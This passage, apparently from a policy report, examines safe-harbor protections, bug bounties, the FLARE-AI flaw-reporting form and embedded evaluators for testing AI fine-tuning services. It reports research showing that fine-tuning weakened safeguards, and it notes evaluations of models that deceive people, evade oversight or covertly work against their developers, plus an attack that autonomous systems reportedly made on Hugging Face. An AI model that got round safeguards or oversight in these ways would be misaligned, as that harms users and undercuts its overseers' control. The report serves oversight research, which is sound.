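- At the lower end, an acceptance within ten files would have only a 2.5 per cent chance, so 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025 and *p* is about 0.25 per cent.

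The lab could tell the company that its screen accepts some prohibited files, but not whether it accepts one in three or one in 400. The company could still fix that gap, but a customer or regulator comparing two services would learn almost nothing.

Over time, bounties would also produce a record of screening failures without evidence of good screening. If a lab sends 200 files and the company rejects them all, the lab has found no flaw, so the company has nothing to pay for and the lab may have nothing to report.

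Some bounties also make the tester easy to recognise. Anthropic requires participants to open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name. Microsoft asks its participants to put a set code in the account name where possible. These markers largely solve the problem of telling testers from attackers, and could spare a testing lab an automatic ban. As with approved access, though, results from identifiable accounts are weaker evidence of how the company treats ordinary customers.

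### The fine-tuning flaw that OpenAI paid for

There is one well-documented case of researchers reporting a fine-tuning flaw through this process. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri et al., 2026) showed that customers could use fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic models despite the companies' checks.

The researchers give the dates on their project page, *Using Harmless Data to create Harmful AI*. They told OpenAI about the problem on 17 January 2025 and filed it as a security bug on 23 January. OpenAI acknowledged it and awarded a bounty on 21 February, five weeks after the first report. Kazdan and colleagues put the award at $2,000. They reported the problem separately to Anthropic on 5 February, and Anthropic acknowledged it 13 days later. They presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026.

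The case shows that OpenAI has considered a failure of fine-tuning safeguards worth paying for, and a lab could cite it to argue that the current safety bounty covers such failures. It is a limited precedent because the researchers filed their report more than a year before that bounty existed, and perhaps also before OpenAI banned "unsolicited safety testing". Their project page mentions no suspension or legal threat, but one favorable outcome doesn't show how either company would treat another team.

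#### What permission to publish means

The researchers also report that both companies gave them permission to publish. They quote a statement for each company and note that the relevant people there endorsed the wording, which makes the statements better evidence than the researchers' recollection alone. According to OpenAI's statement, its fine-tuning team saw the work before publication and understood the flaw.

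On a favourable reading, coordinated disclosure worked, because the companies had time to respond and the public got the paper. Since both companies had agreed to publication, either would find it awkward to sue the researchers for publishing, and a tribunal might well count that agreement against a company that sued.

But if researchers need a company's permission to publish, the company can refuse. It's unclear from the statements whether the team had to ask or did so out of courtesy. Under its current bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. It sets no deadline for its answer, so a lab that followed the policy could wait indefinitely.

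A veto also makes the published record harder to interpret. If a company refused permission for a study and the researchers complied, there might be no paper and no public sign of the refusal. Nobody has shown that this has happened with fine-tuning, but the papers that companies allowed can't rule it out.

The companies' permission to publish also came after the experiments. The statements don't cover whether the researchers had been allowed to run those experiments or whether another team may repeat them.

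### A shared form for reporting flaws

Kazdan and colleagues had to report the problem twice, and OpenAI knew about it 19 days before Anthropic did. In *FLARE-AI* (June 2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues tried to make such reporting easier. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and HackerOne.

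They found five problems:

- **Reporting channels are hard to find.** Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or which one applied to a given flaw.
- **Scopes are unclear and inconsistent.** Some systems take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already happened, and they classify harms differently.
- **Forms ask for different things.** One has 7 fields and another has 53, yet most forms don't ask in a structured way for details that developers need, such as the model version and how the reporter reached it.
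- **Recipients seldom share reports.** The researchers found little evidence that developers pass them to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.
- **Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess.** A reporter could commit an offence by attaching the evidence.

Most of these would affect a lab reporting on fine-tuning. A lab that tested Claude on Bedrock might not know whether to tell Anthropic, Amazon or both. A report that named only the model would also leave out which company's check had failed. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reporting.

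The researchers responded with an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, that accepts every kind of flaw. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops the ordinary submission. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

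The form then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can just download it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally or require the reporter's name. Several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to FLARE-AI.

A lab that had tested four services could use the FLARE-AI form in place of four or more separate forms. Every affected company would also receive the report on the same day, so none would have a head start on a fix. The companies could still disagree on what counts as a flaw, though. FLARE-AI accepts reports of screening failures, but Google and Anthropic would each apply their own rules to decide whether a report qualifies for payment or protection.

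It is too early to know whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future work, along with extending the form to flaws that spread from one system to another through fine-tuning. Most of the people they consulted were from North America and Europe. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes.

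### Why a report cannot authorise the test

By the time a lab has a flaw to report, it has already uploaded the prohibited files. If the terms of service forbade the upload, even a well-written report doesn't undo the breach. The FLARE-AI paper acknowledges that reporting systems leave hard liability questions open, but still calls safe harbors essential.

Permission to test can depend on reporting. HackerOne's AI safe harbor, for instance, protects researchers only if they report their work to the company that adopted it. Without such a promise, a lab's report may be useful to the company mainly as evidence against the lab, because it describes which files the lab sent, when it sent them and what it expected to happen. Leaving out the lab's name helps only a little, since the company could probably match the files to an account in its records.

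A lab can ask for permission before it starts testing. Microsoft treats prior contact as a significant factor in deciding whether a later violation was in good faith, and Anthropic gives an address for asking whether planned research fits its policy. Written approval would help the lab far more than a bounty. But companies don't always reply, as Feffer and colleagues found when they asked for access to closed models.

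A researcher who reports an out-of-scope flaw is unlikely to benefit if the company later widens its scope. Anthropic applies the policy that was in force when the researcher disclosed the flaw, and Microsoft won't pay for a report on a product that it adds to a bounty after the report was submitted.

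## How providers have responded

AI companies have responded to calls for a safe harbor mainly by giving selected outsiders deeper access. They have done much less for uninvited testers. A lab that wants to upload 200 prohibited files to a fine-tuning service has more places to report its results than in early 2024, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft still don't seem to have promised to allow the upload.

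### Where seven companies stood in 2024

Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor paper compares the policies of seven AI companies and links to the documents behind each judgment. None of the companies offered full legal protection for research into non-security flaws.

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Researcher access programme | Appeal against a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and some model safety research | Yes | Yes |
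| Anthropic | Security research only | Limited early access | None found |
| Meta | Security research only | Yes, through Llama 2's published weights | None found |
| Cohere | No promise not to sue, but stress testing allowed | None found | None found |
| Google | None found for safety research | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | None found | Yes |

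Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had the most unusual policy. It allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks through its API, as long as testers immediately reported any output that broke its rules and used it only to document the results responsibly. Cohere did not explicitly promise not to sue, but its usage policy permitted the testing, so a tester who followed the conditions arguably wasn't in breach. That could protect testers better than a promise not to sue, because Cohere would also have had less reason to suspend their accounts.

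Of the companies compared, only OpenAI and Anthropic described in any detail how they enforced their usage policies, and none gave users a specific reason for blocking a particular prompt.

### OpenAI's promise and its later ban

OpenAI has changed its position on safety research more than once. It excluded model safety problems from the bug bounty it launched in 2023 because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to the bounty page, as quoted by TechTarget.

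In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the safe harbor paper, OpenAI widened its legal protection to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies came to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope ambiguous. The word "academic" might exclude journalists and nonprofits. A data screen is separate software from the model it protects, so OpenAI could also have argued that testing the screen wasn't "model safety research".

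It is unclear whether the promise still exists. OpenAI's disclosure policy, in a version dated 20 November 2025 that was still online in June 2026, welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but contains neither of the 2024 phrases nor any promise not to sue. The wording could still be on a separate bug bounty page, to which the policy refers researchers for detailed rules. An OpenAI help page still says the disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation for testing and which kinds of testing are in scope. The November 2025 version explains neither, so the help page probably describes an older, longer version.

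On the day it updated the disclosure policy, OpenAI (2025) published rules for giving security flaws a public identifying number. The rules exclude jailbreaks and "policy bypasses", and OpenAI asks people to report safety problems through other channels. Its usage policy already banned "unsolicited safety testing". Four months after publishing the rules, OpenAI opened the bounty for safety and abuse problems, through which it accepts some of the reports it had turned away in 2023.

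#### Which text would prevail

If the 2024 promise is still in force somewhere, a lab whose work fits its wording should be able to rely on it despite the ban. When two terms in a contract conflict, California courts normally follow the more specific one, and a promise to a defined group of researchers is more specific than a ban on everyone. The lab could also argue that the two don't conflict, because the ban covers only *unsolicited* testing and a company that publicly invites a kind of research has solicited it.

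OpenAI would have two decent replies. The ban is newer than the promise, and the promise may have been part of a vulnerability policy that was never meant to change the usage policy. A court or arbitrator might accept either reply, but OpenAI would then have to explain why it had published a promise that protected nobody.

If OpenAI has withdrawn the promise, the ban very probably prevails. A lab that tested in 2024 could still argue that it relied on what OpenAI had published at the time, but a lab starting now could hardly claim to rely on wording it knew OpenAI had removed.

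Even under the interpretation most favorable to the lab, the promise wouldn't stop OpenAI from closing the lab's account. Before testing, a lab should therefore save a dated copy of the rules it is relying on and ask OpenAI in writing whether they cover fine-tuning.

### What testers can rely on now

OpenAI's change is the clearest public response any of the seven companies has made to the safe harbor campaign, though it came about five weeks before the open letter. No major provider seems to have issued a formal public reply to the letter.

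HackerOne customers can adopt its AI safe harbor by accepting a standard text, and can then display a banner on their HackerOne profile. This would take Anthropic little effort because it already runs bounties through HackerOne. When HackerOne announced the text in January 2026, CyberScoop named no adopters, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. Not answering a reporter is weak evidence of a company's position, and some companies may have adopted the text since, but no fine-tuning provider is publicly known to have done so.

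The table shows what four providers' published rules offer an uninvited safety tester.

| Provider | What a safety tester can use | Screening of fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safety bounty, case-by-case exceptions for partners, and possibly the 2024 promise | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Bounties for its own systems and for some jailbreaks, and otherwise prior authorisation | Not mentioned |
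| Google | Bounties for security flaws in AI products, with jailbreaks excluded | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | An invitation to try to bypass models' restrictions from one's own account, subject to the service's terms | Not mentioned |

Testing may still be allowed where the entry is "Not mentioned," but a lab would have to infer permission from rules written for something else, and a university's lawyers seldom approve a project on that basis. Microsoft's invitation is the most useful of the four because it needs no application, but none of the provisions in the table is a technical safe harbor. A lab that plans to test Amazon Bedrock, Mistral AI's service or Tinker should ask those companies directly.

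### Programmes for chosen researchers

Companies have put more effort into programmes they control. OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers whom it vets through applications. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions each piece of work and chooses which members to use, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a programme on AI safety and misuse.

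OpenAI also lets selected organisations test models before release, a practice it says dates back to GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of whether the model could work autonomously for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. These assessments of the finished model don't show what happens when a customer uploads a file to fine-tune it.

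Programmes like these have helped some researchers a good deal, particularly when they include free credit, but Longpre and colleagues found that some applicants never hear back.

In early 2026 four companies gave more extensive access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used each company's most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before answering, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. The companies were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could include in the public one.

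### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026 the main new idea has been the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company and sees some of what its own researchers see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators that month and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge.

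#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

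Two METR publications, about two weeks apart, show how the terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

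Under the new terms, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could help other AI developers move faster.

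The company removed nothing when it had a veto but a great deal after giving the veto up, most likely because the reviewers had deeper access the second time. A team inside the company sees many more secrets than reviewers who read one report, and its best evidence is often the most sensitive. Deeper access can therefore produce better-founded conclusions that readers are less able to check. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

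#### Four organisations at OpenAI

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It had already set out four areas and seven principles for such work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements differ a good deal in scope.

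| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can discuss publicly |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably its monitoring systems later | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
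| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will also publish some |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most complete access terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for six weeks from early December Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and will publish its requests and any refusals.

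Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This is a real check on OpenAI's managers, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public won't see the unredacted report.

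Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. Under these terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

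Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Transluce describes the access in its own pilot as "not comparable" to that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

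### Whether any of them will look at fine-tuning services

The project announcements don't mention the screening of customers' training data. OpenAI's four projects focus on how its models behave during training and internal use. Apollo and METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's own models, not the checks on what customers upload.

METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access, but customers fine-tune Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Even an evaluator with the same access as an Anthropic employee would not see how Amazon screens the 200 files.

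OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes to new jobs on 6 January 2027. Transluce's six weeks will end around the middle of that month, so the fuller assessment it hopes to begin afterwards would come too late to test new jobs.

An embedded evaluator could do this work very well if a provider allowed it. The evaluator could run files through the data screen alone, without training a harmful model or fearing a ban. If the screen rejected all 2,000 files in a test, the evaluator could put the acceptance rate at no more than about 0.15 per cent, a tenth of the bound a lab gets from 200 rejected files. The evaluator could also see which check caught each file and learn the thresholds, which outsiders can only guess at.

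Publishing the result might be harder, because a rejection rate measured inside the company is arguably non-public information, and under terms like Transluce's the provider could ask the evaluator to redact it. A lab that measures the rate from an ordinary account makes its own record of how a commercial service treated a customer. The provider might object that the test broke its terms, but it would have much more trouble claiming that the rate is confidential.

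### The argument over who chooses

Anthropic argues for selecting evaluators partly because there is safety-relevant information it doesn't want to publish. It says some of this information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing resources and training. Trusted evaluators can examine that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have expertise, because tests of advanced models can go wrong in subtle ways, and to be independent, which it takes to include holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

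Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using the model internally. Its example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose long before development reached the version that outsiders usually test. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which outsiders can't inspect through an account. Apollo benefits from the access it is arguing for, but its point about timing is sound.

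Critics mostly object to Anthropic's control over the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

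Gyges was writing about the pledge, a month before the team's access began, and METR has since shown some independence. According to NPR, METR's November report on Anthropic has led some people in the field to call for new regulation, which a captured evaluator's report would be unlikely to do. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and, unlike a bank with a supervisor placed in it by a regulator, could presumably end the arrangement.

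Longpre and colleagues had raised a broader concern in 2024, citing research on the conflicts of interest that arise when the party being examined chooses its examiner. They also doubted that a small invited group could represent the range of people who use these systems. A team of six inside an AI company also has limited time and will reasonably spend it on the company's newest and most powerful models, so it might never prioritize a weak screen on a fine-tuning service for older models.

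Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued in EconoTimes' report on the METR team that access and repeatable tests both matter. Almost nobody can repeat an embedded assessment, but a second lab with its own account could repeat a 200-file test in a week if the provider let it.

The providers' reasons are good reasons to control who sees training data, unreleased models and internal messages. They are weaker grounds for forbidding tests of a product the company already sells to the public, because an outside lab doesn't need confidential information to count how many files a screen rejects. The remaining worry is that tests can create harmful models, which a company could address with rules on containment and deletion. Transluce, which benefits from being selected, also says that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other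 researchers.

### Pledged and required audits

Governments have also begun to ask for outside scrutiny, but mostly from auditors the companies hire. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic says signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping that commitment.

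The pledge is voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor could ask a provider how well its fine-tuning screen works, and a provider that expects the question might measure this more carefully. But neither the accord nor the Illinois law permits a lab to upload a prohibited file or stops the provider from banning the lab for doing so.

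The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a safe harbor. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed it, while Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter applies to models powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models after release, and to publish the criteria for choosing them.

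They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing their findings. The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal, such as not disrupting the service, not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure procedure. The company can ordinarily delay publication for no more than 30 working days (about six weeks), about half the usual 90-day period in the American proposal.

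The code's ban on technical retaliation should cover account suspension, which HackerOne's standard text does not expressly mention. But the ban protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its own criteria, so a lab that tests uninvited can't rely on it. The code also provides for access to models, but a provider could argue that the screen on uploaded training data is a separate system. Claude 3 Haiku and other small or older models that customers can fine-tune may not count as systemic-risk models at all. To use the code, a lab would have to apply to the provider, explain why customised models contribute to a systemic risk, and request access to the fine-tuning service as well.
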